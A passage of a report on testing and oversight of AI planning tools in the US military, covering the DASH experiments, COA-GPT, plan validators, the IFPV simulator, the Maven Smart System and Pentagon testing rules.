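The argument also assumes that staff will spend the saved time on checking. An officer's account of a larger Air Force experiment in May 2026 suggests that they may use it to complete more tasks instead. The experiment, called MASH, linked the three decisions from 2025 into one process. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, as saying that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could complete five or six in that time with the tool. At that pace, each task got about ten minutes, including any review. Sochia described the tool's options as accurate, but the release gives no error rate.

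Linking the tools allows one error to cause another. If the first tool misidentifies what can be done about a target, the second will choose a weapon for the wrong purpose and the third will build a plan around that choice. If errors are independent and each of the three steps is right 97% of the time, the result is right 91% of the time. If each step is right 70% of the time, the result is right 34% of the time. Battle managers acted as evaluators during the experiment and looked for limits in the tools' logic, so they may have corrected some of these errors.

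In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that data analysis was still under way but early trends again showed much faster decisions. A leader of the experiment also reported a marked increase in the number and quality of COAs in the second week. Neither gave a viability rate, so it is unclear whether the linked tools came close to the previous year's 97%.

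The Air Force held another DASH experiment in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes harder scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed during the battle. Operators had to weigh trade-offs in ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. New software measured each run and showed developers and operators the results immediately. The release, published in September, gives no figures for speed, viability or errors.

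Harder problems make the experiments more realistic but the results harder to grade. Graders who agree that an infrared weapon will fail in thick cloud may still disagree about whether a plan that risks a tanker to save a ship is viable. A single percentage would hide that disagreement unless the Air Force also published how often its graders agreed.

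## Battle planning with language models and separate plan checkers

The US Army Research Laboratory has published more about its planning software, COA-GPT, than the Air Force has about the tools in DASH. COA-GPT uses a language model to write courses of action, and the laboratory has published the instructions it gave the model. Researchers can check a language model's plans with a separate program, such as a plan validator or a simulation with an artificial enemy.

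### How COA-GPT writes a plan

Goecks and Waytowich (2024) describe the first version in *COA-GPT*. They put everything into a prompt, the text to which a language model responds, and sent it to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo rather than training their own model. When they added a map image showing the forces, they used a related model, GPT-4 Vision.

The prompt described the model as a military commander's assistant and gave the mission, the coordinates of four bridges, and the type and position of every friendly and enemy unit. It also included five sentences of doctrine, which named the forms of manoeuvre, such as envelopment and frontal attack, and the main offensive and defensive tasks, with little guidance on when to use each one. The model therefore had to draw on what it had learned from its training text.

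The model could give a unit only two kinds of order: move to a point and fight any enemy on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit. Each COA had to include an order for every friendly unit and an explanation of why the plan was feasible, acceptable and suitable. The same model wrote the explanation, so it was not an independent check. Another program then turned the orders into commands for a simulation and drew them on a map. The commander could ask for changes in plain English.

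Even the sample plan in the prompt contained mistakes. One order used a command that was not on the permitted list, and another, for an aviation unit, had an infantry unit's identification number. A short program with no knowledge of tactics could catch such mistakes in the model's own plans by comparing each order with the lists of commands and units.

### The 2024 experiment

Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT in a version of the strategy game StarCraft II that Army researchers had adapted to a scenario called TigerClaw. Sixteen friendly units, mostly tanks, had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. The game's built-in program controlled the enemy units. They held fixed positions at the crossings and fired on anything within range, while their one aviation unit flew a fixed patrol.

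The researchers generated five plans with each variant of COA-GPT and ran each plan ten times. They compared the results with 15 games played by a human expert and with published scores for programs that had learned the scenario by trial and error, including one that had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. Without any human feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than any of those programs. After feedback, the best version's average score was 3.4% lower than the expert's. This was a good result in early 2024 for a general-purpose model that had never trained on the scenario and wrote each plan in seconds.

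However, the feedback supplied much of the plan. The researchers always sent the same two messages so that they treated every plan alike. In the second, they told the model to send only the scout to one bridge, split the other ground units into two groups, and advance them on the enemy's artillery. The improved score therefore partly measures how well the model followed a person's plan.

The scoring also penalized losses lightly. A side gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit it destroyed, and lost 10 for each unit that retreated or died. A force that crossed with all 16 units, destroyed all 17 enemies and lost ten units would score 230, the same as a force that crossed with all 16, destroyed seven enemies and lost none. COA-GPT lost more units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because it gave each unit a single order at the start,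 while the expert and the learned programs could issue new orders throughout the battle.

Each average is also weaker evidence than 50 independent runs would provide, because it depends on only five plans. Each plan was run ten times, but the game is mostly deterministic, so those ten runs were nearly identical. All the plans faced the same enemy in the same place, and that enemy could not change its tactics. Goecks and Waytowich planned to test other terrain and forces, and hoped that future simulations would give the enemy commander intentions and a strategy.

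### COA-GPT at Fort Irwin in 2026

A later version was part of Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* calls the software a scientific platform for speeding up mission planning. Officers at several headquarters can now sketch on a shared map to show the software what they want. This may reduce misunderstandings, which program manager Amar Marathe called a major scientific hurdle.

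According to the full release on the military news service DVIDS, the software could cut planning from days or hours to seconds. The release does not include how many plans COA-GPT produced at Fort Irwin, how many were usable, or how they compared with a human staff's plans. The laboratory runs regular experiments with soldiers and may have unpublished measurements. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, note that there are few public evaluations of complete systems of this kind because of secrecy, although the US military already uses a language model in real operations through its Maven Smart System.

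Marathe also said that researchers can swap COA-GPT's components without rebuilding the system. This is convenient for experiments, but each new language model makes earlier test results less relevant. The 2024 scores come from tests with GPT-4 and are poor evidence about any later version.

### What a language model changes for testers

Remote Agent's engineers could look up the rule that the spacecraft must point in one direction while its engine ran. In a language model, whatever corresponds to such a rule is spread across billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to list the rules the model follows. Proofs like those for the small ACAS Xu networks are far beyond current methods for a network this large. A tester can ask the model what rules it used, but the answer is also generated text and may not describe how the model produced the plan.

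The same prompt can also produce different plans. A language model writes a few letters at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Goecks and Waytowich attribute the variation in COA-GPT's scores to differences among the plans it generated.

This makes test results harder to interpret. Suppose a tester submits 100 different missions once each and gets ten bad plans. The model may always fail on those ten missions, in which case more attempts would never help with them. Or it may fail one time in ten on every mission, in which case three attempts at the same mission would all fail only once in a thousand. The tester can tell which is true by repeating each mission, but ten repetitions produce ten times as many plans to judge. Remote Agent's planner also used random numbers, but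 its testers could set the seed and get the same plan again.

Language models are also harder to retest after an update. When one rule in a domain model changes, testers can concentrate on the plans that use that rule, but retraining a language model can change its behaviour on any task, including those it used to do well. A staff would therefore have to repeat the whole test suite after each update. If it rented the model from a company, it would also need a guarantee that the company would not change the model without notice.

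### Frontier models on formal planning problems

The tests by Corrêa and colleagues give a rough idea of the size of these effects. The table shows their results before and after renaming for the eight types of problem, each with 45 tasks. Scorpion Maidu was the best of the three classical planners overall.

| Problem | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, renamed | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
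| Restack blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Make and serve sandwiches | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Paint floor tiles | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Run a lift | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Direct planetary rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Push boxes through a maze | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Deliver packages by truck | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
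| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini's overall lead comes from problems with repetitive solutions, such as making sandwiches. On the rover problem, in which several vehicles divide up the observations and send back the data, it solved only about half as many tasks as the classical planner. That problem is probably the closest of the eight to military planning, so a staff that chose a planner by total score could easily choose the wrong one.

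The comparison also sets Gemini against one classical planner at a time, but a staff could run all three classical planners on every task and use any valid plan. Adding up the best classical score on each type of problem gives 253, so the three together would solve at least 253 tasks, more than Gemini's 245.

Renaming did not always lower the scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more delivery tasks with random names than with the original ones. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but they show that a score with one set of names is only a rough guide to the score with another. A model update can also have uneven effects. On the renamed tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 28 more than its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, but on the block problem it solved 31, compared with 39 for Gemini 3 Pro.

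Random names might not fully hide a familiar problem. The researchers saw in Gemini's written reasoning that it regularly recognised four of the eight problems from their structure alone, for example by noticing that a task involved pushing boxes around a grid. It may therefore have remembered methods from its training text. But on the four problems it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total after the renaming, so memory cannot explain most of its success.

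The benchmark differs greatly from an air staff's work. Any valid plan counted as a success, however wasteful, and the tasks had no opponent. Corrêa and his co-authors also left out temporal planning, in which actions take time and can overlap, and numeric planning, which involves quantities such as fuel. An air staff needs both to schedule take-off slots and stay within fuel limits, so good scores on these tasks are only indirect evidence that a model can handle either.

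### Checking a plan against a fuel limit

A staff can guard against some of a language model's errors by having a plan validator accept or reject each plan the model proposes. Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft takes off with 8,000 kg of fuel. It must photograph a radar and a bridge, then land with at least 1,000 kg left. The domain model gives the fuel needed for each leg, and the validator subtracts it step by step.

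| Plan | Step | Change in fuel (kg) | Fuel left (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Base to radar | −2,500 | 5,500 |
| First | Radar to bridge | −2,000 | 3,500 |
| First | Bridge to base | −3,000 | 500 |
| Second | Base to radar | −2,500 | 5,500 |
| Second | Radar to tanker | −1,000 | 4,500 |
| Second | Refuel | +2,000 | 6,500 |
| Second | Tanker to bridge | −1,500 | 5,000 |
| Second | Bridge to base | −3,000 | 2,000 |

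The validator rejects the first plan because the aircraft would land with 500 kg less fuel than its required reserve. The staff's software sends this result back to the language model, which adds a tanker, and the validator accepts the second plan. The validator's check does not depend on how the model produced either plan, so it works equally well after the model is updated or the prompt is reworded.

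When a validator checks a language model's plans, it rejects many wrong ones and leaves the staff with no plan for those tasks. A staff using Gemini 3.1 Pro and a validator on Corrêa's original tasks would have received no plan for 115 of the 360. This is much safer than receiving 115 plans with hidden faults, but the staff would still need another planner or enough time to plan by hand. More attempts would help only on tasks the model sometimes solves.

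Corrêa and colleagues used VAL, a validator that Howey, Long and Fox describe in *VAL* (2004). Howey and colleagues first built it to judge several thousand plans in an international planning competition, then extended it for a space operations project in which people wrote some of the plans. When VAL rejects a plan, it also suggests repairs, which a language model could use.

Quantities that change continuously are harder to check than the fuel in the example. Howey and colleagues give the condition t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 for times between 0 and 3. If the expression were a battery's margin above its minimum charge, it would be 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at time 1. A validator that checked only the start and end would miss the failure. VAL instead looks for any moment when the margin crosses zero.

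This works well when the margin follows a polynomial, a sum of powers of time like the one above. The researchers proved that the margin will be a polynomial if no quantity's rate of change depends on the quantity itself and the calculations avoid certain divisions. Real aircraft don't meet the first condition, because a heavier aircraft burns fuel faster and the fuel is part of its weight. A modeller might assume a constant burn rate, and the validator would then check the plan against the simplified model.

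### Errors in the validators

Validators can also contain errors. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that VAL accepted some faulty plans and crashed on some correct ones, and that another validator, INVAL, sometimes ran forever on correct plans. Accepting a faulty plan is the most serious of these errors because it defeats the purpose of the check and, unlike a crash or an endless run, gives the staff no sign that something is wrong.

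Abdulaziz and Lammich attribute the risk partly to a conflict between speed and clarity. VAL's code was optimised for speed, which made it hard to see whether the code matched the rules of the planning language. INVAL follows the rules more closely but runs much more slowly. Abdulaziz and Lammich avoided the conflict by writing two versions of their validator in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. The first defines mathematically what a valid plan is, and the second is a fast program. They then proved that the two always give the same answer.

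People still have to read the first version and decide whether it matches what they intended. This is easier because its definition of a valid plan takes only about 50 lines, compared with 224 in VAL and 163 in INVAL, although the three programs support different features. The researchers also proved that the definition has several expected consequences, such as that a correctly written plan can never produce a badly formed description of the world. The finished validator was about as fast as VAL.

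The proof covers only part of the planning language. The project's page, *PDDL Plan Validator*, describes that part as STRIPS, the formalism of true-or-false facts that Bylander studied. The validator therefore could not subtract 2,500 kg from a fuel load. A modeller could instead use a separate fact for each fuel level, in steps of 500 kg, and round each leg's consumption up for safety. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022), by Abdulaziz and Koller, extends the approach to actions that take time.

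Abdulaziz and Lammich also left out a feature whose meaning was unclear. The planning language lets a modeller declare that a type of object belongs to "either" of two broader types, and existing validators seem to interpret this differently. If a staff declared its drones as either aircraft or munitions, one validator might accept a plan to refuel a drone and another might reject it, even if both worked as their programmers intended.

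A plan validator cannot check a planner's report that no plan exists, because there is no plan to validate. According to *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020), a leading planner sometimes wrongly reported that a problem had no solution of a certain length. A commander who trusted such a report might abandon a feasible mission. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) addresses this gap with a verified program that checks a certificate, a written proof that no plan exists.

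### Valid plans that would still fail

Even a perfect validator would miss an error in its domain model, like the second radar in the earlier example. Suppose a headwind that the model doesn't account for raises the fuel needed for the flight home from 3,000 to 4,200 kg. The second plan would bring the aircraft back with 800 kg, below its reserve, but the validator would still accept it. If the modeller had forgotten the reserve rule, the validator would have accepted the first plan too.

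Having the language model write the domain model too would save staff time, but a model that left the reserve out of a flight plan might also leave it out of the rules. The validator would then approve the faulty plan. It is safer to have people who know the aircraft review the rules separately, as spacecraft engineers did for Remote Agent.

Some goals are hard to write as rules. Howey and colleagues mention goals that are political, ambiguous, secret or likely to change, and note that VAL can still show whether a plan is executable. A commander would then need to judge only whether the plan is wise. But whether the plan would work also depends on what the enemy does, so some researchers test plans in simulated battles.

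### IFPV's simulated enemy

*IFPV*, by Huang, Hu and colleagues at Zhengzhou University in China (2026), combines a language-model planner, a rule checker and a simulated opponent. In its scenario, bombers and fighters face air defences around a command centre. One language-model agent looks for routes, a second estimates each route's success, losses and duration, and a third writes a timed plan. The rule checker returns any violations for repair, as in the fuel example.

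The plan then goes into a simulator, where the attacking side follows it exactly. A smaller language model controls the defence by predicting where the aircraft will go next and using these predictions to direct the defenders' fire. The researchers trained this model on records of simulated battles and gave extra weight to prediction errors about the most important targets, such as bombers.

Against a simpler opponent that made no predictions, the three agents' plans succeeded in 86% of runs, compared with 72% for a single language model's plans. Average loss on the paper's measure was 1.33 for the agents and 2.28 for the single model. The paper's summary reports these differences as relative gains of 19.4% and 41.7%. Against the predicting opponent, the agents' plans succeeded in 61% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in 49%.

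The researchers also ran seven plans against three versions of the opponent. The results show how much a simulated test depends on the opponent used. The table gives the share of runs in which each plan succeeded.

| Plan | No predictions | Ordinary training | Extra weight on important targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 90% | 53.3% |
| 2 | 66% | 80% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 84% | 50% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 66% | 60% | 60.0% |
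| 5 | 68% | 70% | 66.7% |
| 6 | 74% | 60% | 60.0% |
| 7 | 78% | 80% | 73.3% |

Plan 3 ranked first of the seven plans against the opponent without predictions and last against the one with ordinary training, while Plan 1 ranked the other way round. Huang and colleagues suggest that decoys misled the opponent with ordinary training. A staff that tested plans only against that opponent would have chosen Plan 1 and expected it to succeed nine times in ten, but it succeeded little more than half the time against the better-trained opponent.

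The paper's summary also claims that the predicting opponent raised the average "suppression rate" by 31.8%. The main text defines this rate as the share of runs in which a plan fails, but an appendix defines it as hits divided by shots. In the detailed results for four language models' plans, the rate rises from 66.2% to 71.5%, an increase of about 8%. For the seven plans in the table, it rises from 28.9% to 40.0%, an increase of about 39%. Neither increase matches the claim. The predicting opponent seems to be stronger, but it is unclear by how much.

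Huang and colleagues checked their opponent's predictions more carefully than they checked the simulator. The opponent's average error in predicting positions was 0.18 map units, compared with 0.95 for the best general-purpose model they tried. But the training and test data came from the same simulator, so the low error shows only that the opponent had learned how aircraft move in that simulator. The battles take place on a flat map of 260 by 160 units and last at most 20 simulated seconds. They report no comparison with real exercises or another simulator to show whether the simulated hit rates and losses are realistic.

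The simulator's ranking of seven plans differed from a ranking by human experts only in the order of the top two. This gives the simulator some support, though the experts may share its assumptions about air defence. If the plans are numbered as in the table, it is unclear why the ranking puts Plan 7 last for flying into crossfire when the table gives it the highest success rate against the strongest opponent.

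The opponent also learned to predict movements rather than to win. An attacker trained to win, like the one that beat KataGo, might defeat plans that survived IFPV's test. Each defeat would give the staff a specific weakness to examine, such as a route through overlapping missile ranges. The staff would need to confirm that real missiles had those ranges before redesigning the plan.

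## The Maven Smart System and the rules for testing before use

American commanders have already used the Maven Smart System in a war, while COA-GPT and IFPV are experiments. Maven is a software platform that combines many sources of military data and helps staffs find targets and plan strikes. More than 100,000 people use it, and its parts keep changing. The Pentagon has rules for testing AI before use, but the most detailed ones do not cover language models. Since January 2026, a Pentagon board has also had the power to waive any requirement not set by statute.

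### Parts, users and uses

Palantir, an American software company, develops Maven and runs it for the government, which owns it. The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons* lists drone video, satellite images, troop records and the state of supplies among the data Maven combines. Image-recognition programs pick out objects in the video. Officials say Maven also processes about six million pages of text a day, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026).

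In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract to give the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five major commands, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said that about 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). On 1 October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including the reserves. Until then only certain Marine units could use it, and only on one secret network.

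Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting as well as targeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), and Marines use it to file situation reports that they used to handle manually. The Pentagon's AI chief, cited in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data analysis systems. One platform is simpler to maintain than ten, but an error in it reaches more people, and a staff has fewer other systems to check it against.

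### What is known about its use against Iran

The official claims about Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, are mostly about volume. At the conference Harper covered, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of 342 a day. Terrill reports that officials claimed they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. Neither figure shows how much of the work Maven did on each target, or how many targets staffs had chosen before the war.

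In CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, retired admiral Mark Montgomery estimates that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them, with a person still involved. An unnamed source told CBS that Claude, Anthropic's language model, mainly sorted and summarised intelligence reports, and that people still ran the targeting.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) describe a larger role in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. Relying on a newspaper report, they write that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Their account and the CBS source's could both be right if "generating" a target meant collecting the reports that pointed to it. A tester would need to know whether Claude was summarising reports or ranking targets, because leaving a hospital out of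 a summary and ranking a hospital first are different faults that need different tests.

There is no public count of wrong targets, misleading summaries or proposals that officers rejected. An error rate of one in a thousand would mean the campaign hit 13 wrong targets, one in a hundred would mean 130, and the official totals are consistent with either. The best-known possible error is a strike on 28 February that hit a girls' school, and the United States was likely responsible for it. CBS could not verify whether the military had used Claude in that strike, so the case is not evidence for or against Maven.

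### Why one test of Maven is not enough

Remote Agent's testers struggled to keep up with its new releases, and Maven changes in more ways. Its operators connect new data, its developers update the image-recognition programs, and its language models can be swapped. Stanley said that operators also take a process and rebuild it to improve it, so a unit may follow a different procedure in October from the one testers saw in June.

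The choice of language model alone has changed a great deal. At first, Anthropic's was the only frontier model the Pentagon had authorised for its most highly classified networks. In March 2026, during a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use, the Pentagon ordered the removal of the company's products within six months. By May it had authorised eight vendors, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Whatever officers learned about Claude's mistakes in the first weeks of the war is weak evidence of the mistakes another company's model would make.

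Suppose a staff can choose among eight models, and each of ten data feeds may be working or not. That gives 8 × 2^10, or 8,192, configurations. All-pairs testing would need at least 16 of them, which is manageable, but it could miss a fault that appears only when a certain model runs without two particular feeds. Testers would also have to repeat each case because the models' answers vary. If each vendor released four models a year and the staff adopted them all, the set of models would change every 11 days on average.

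An update can also cause a fault in a part that nobody touched. For example, an improved image-recognition program might start labelling some trucks "possible launcher" instead of "truck". The new label is more cautious, and the program would pass its own test. But a language model that condenses forty such reports into one paragraph might drop the word "possible". A program that ranks targets would then treat the truck as a launcher, and only a test of all three programs together would reveal the error.

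### Directive 3000.09 and the limits of "weapon system"

The Pentagon's best-known rule on military autonomy is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), deals mainly with semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous ones, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once activated.

Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon works in realistic conditions against adaptive enemies who take countermeasures. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator. The requirement to test against adaptive enemies is stricter than the grading in the CADET and DASH experiments, where no opponent searched for weaknesses in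 the tools.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. A weapon needs both approvals again if changes to its algorithms, mission, targets or expected countermeasures mean that it no longer matches what the officials approved. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a manned base against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review but still need testing. Patriot in automatic mode would probably be exempt, despite the shootdowns of 2003.

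Planning tools seem to fall outside the directive, which excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Software that only drafts a list of targets for an officer to approve applies no force. The boundary is less clear if the software sends approved targets straight to a weapon, or if the officer approves hundreds at a time.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. This would bring planning software under the directive's strongest requirement, the test against an adaptive enemy. It would also require two new approvals from senior officials for any large change of model, which would be hard to combine with monthly updates. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours a narrower update of the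 existing definitions.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific ways of testing it. This is true of AI that only advises a staff, but slightly overstated for AI in weapons, which the directive requires to withstand attacks and spoofing.

### Manual 5000.101, clause by clause

A second, broader rule, Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers AI-enabled systems in general, whether or not they are weapons. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and governs operational tests, in which real users try a system under realistic conditions, and live-fire tests, which examine how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is.

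The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled. Paragraph 1.1.b excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types until test procedures for them mature. The manual therefore probably covers Maven's image-recognition programs, but it excludes Maven's language models. It would also exclude COA-GPT and the learned route planners that RAND tried. A classical planner fits the manual's broad definition of AI, but many of the provisions concern training data, which such a planner doesn't have.

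Several other clauses would be useful for any planner.

| Paragraph | Requirement | Value for testing a planner |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2.b(1) | Keep an independent set of realistic test cases from the developers, with some new and some faulty inputs | Developers cannot tune the planner to the test missions |
| 3.2.b(3) | Test the AI together with its other components and its users | Exposes faults like the lost word "possible" |
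| 3.3.a(3) | Assess whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour | Would supply the catch rate missing from the published DASH results |
| 3.3.b | Define how much testing is enough, for example by comparing combinations of conditions in the tests with those in real use | Amounts to a coverage measure |
| 3.4 | Include data poisoning and other attacks on the AI | Covers an enemy who corrupts the planner's inputs |
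| 3.3.c and 3.7.a | Evaluate the effects of updates, and decide in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding | Gives a new model a test of its own |
| 4.3.b | Support a return to an earlier version if problems occur | Lets a staff withdraw a bad update |

The manual leaves the maximum failure rate and the minimum number of tests to each programme. The techniques it names include combinatorial testing, of which the all-pairs tests for Remote Agent were a simple form, and differential testing, which compares similar programs and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault. Differential testing would work poorly for two language models that had learned the same mistake from similar text.

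Although the manual excludes generative AI, it tells test organisations to plan for hallucinations, which it defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. The manual evidently anticipates language models in systems under test, but it does not settle how to test them. Leaving that open was defensible in December 2024, but it became harder to defend once commanders were using such a model in a war.

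The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing includes adversarial tests among its methods, but it is only advice, so a programme manager can ignore it without a waiver.

### Cuts to the operational test office

Both the directive and the manual depend on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office reviews the test plans of major programmes. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and gave it seven days to end its contractor support. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, which cites a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office sent out six rounds of layoff notices between June and October. In November a temporary funding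 law halted layoffs across the government, and the office's staffing then partly recovered.

The armed services' own test agencies run most of the tests, so the cut does not prove that testing became worse. But the office is the outside reviewer of the services' plans, and it is responsible for approving exceptions to the manual for the systems it oversees. It now has fewer people to do this work while the number of AI projects grows.

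Two other GAO reports suggest that the Pentagon lacked testing capacity more broadly. In December 2025 the GAO made 13 recommendations for updating test policy to get weapons to troops sooner, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). In October 2026 it published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after fielding. The division that teaches the department's guidelines on responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are too few for a reliable percentage, and some were at an early stage, but the answers about monitoring are still relevant because frequently updated systems need monitoring after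 fielding.

### The January 2026 strategy and NSPM-11

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy, signed by Hegseth, that treats military AI as a race. It orders the department's AI office to arrange with suppliers to make the latest models available to troops within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying models. It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible "blockers" of rapid fielding. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the authority of the under secretary for research and engineering and may "waive non-statutory requirements".

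Agent Network, one of the strategy's seven leading projects, is meant to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The strategy requires monthly reports on how fast such projects deploy and update their software, and bases later funding mainly on how much people use it and how it affects missions. It does not explicitly require error rates. Kane and Chaudhry write that the department missed its own July deadline for showing the first results of the seven projects.

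On 5 June, President Trump signed a broader order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which calls for faster AI adoption across the defence and intelligence agencies. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets it as a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first", but Section 2(c) also orders agencies to implement rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification of their AI. It also requires them to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would prevent unannounced model updates that could invalidate a staff's test results.

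The one-month deadline for deploying new models comes from the January strategy. Kane and Chaudhry write that NSPM-11 imposes it on agencies, but the published text contains no such deadline. NSPM-11 gave agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so that they can take on new models quickly. It gave the Secretary of War and the intelligence agencies the same 120 days, which ended on 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. White House officials review those methods first, and some may stay classified.

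### What the board may waive and what the law requires

The board's power to waive rules is limited to "non-statutory" ones. It can apparently waive Pentagon directives and manuals, because they are the department's own policy. It cannot waive an Act of Congress, and it has no authority to overrule the president.

| Requirement | Source | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | Apparently |
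| Operational testing of AI by the listed methods | Manual 5000.101 | Apparently |
| Testing and verification of AI in general | NSPM-11 | No, but the order sets no amount of testing |
| Initial operational testing of major weapon programmes before full production | Section 4171 of Title 10, US Code | No |
| Survivability and lethality testing of major systems | Section 4172 of Title 10 | No, though the law has a waiver procedure of its own |

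The statutes may have little effect on a platform like Maven because Congress wrote them for weapons that go from a small first batch to a production line, and software has no such step. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered that Maven become a program of record by the end of September, which would give it a formal, lasting place in the budget. That may bring more oversight, but it does not by itself make Maven a weapon. The strongest remaining requirement for its language models is probably the general sentence in NSPM-11, but section 7 of the same memorandum makes it unenforceable in court.

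NSPM-11 also has waivers, but they concern contracts and do not excuse anyone from testing an AI system. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but may grant exceptions of up to a year, for example to keep a supplier's product for testing.

It is not entirely clear which of the older rules remain in force. NSPM-11 ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. By late October there was no reliable public report of a new version, so the 2023 text still appears to be in force. Neither the strategy nor NSPM-11 cancels Manual 5000.101, but both order officials to bring existing guidance into line with them, so the manual could change. It is also not publicly clear which test requirements, if any, the board has waived.

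### The British policy

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, sets out Britain's main policy on defence AI. It covers AI across the ministry's work, not only in weapons, so it applies to a planning system that advises a military staff. The policy turns five ethical principles, including reliability, into duties that apply from a system's first requirements through its years in service. It makes named senior officers responsible for ensuring that their organisations carry out these duties.

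A British official therefore cannot avoid the policy by arguing that a planning tool is not a weapon, as an American official apparently could with Directive 3000.09. But JSP 936 is the ministry's internal policy, not an Act of Parliament, so it has the same legal weakness as the American directive and manual. Testers working under these broad duties must also still decide how many plans to check before they can call a planner reliable.

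### Arguments for and against speed

Hegseth mainly argues that delay is dangerous too. Under the January strategy, the department is to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend. He describes barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks" in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, likewise says that "speed defines victory in the AI era" in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

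The argument is strong when the old tool also makes mistakes. If a staff gets 1,000 recommendations a day and the new model would cut the error rate from 3% to 2%, a month's delay would mean 300 extra wrong recommendations. Use also reveals faults that testing missed, such as Remote Agent's deadlock in flight. The strategy therefore calls for feedback from operators within days, followed by quick updates.

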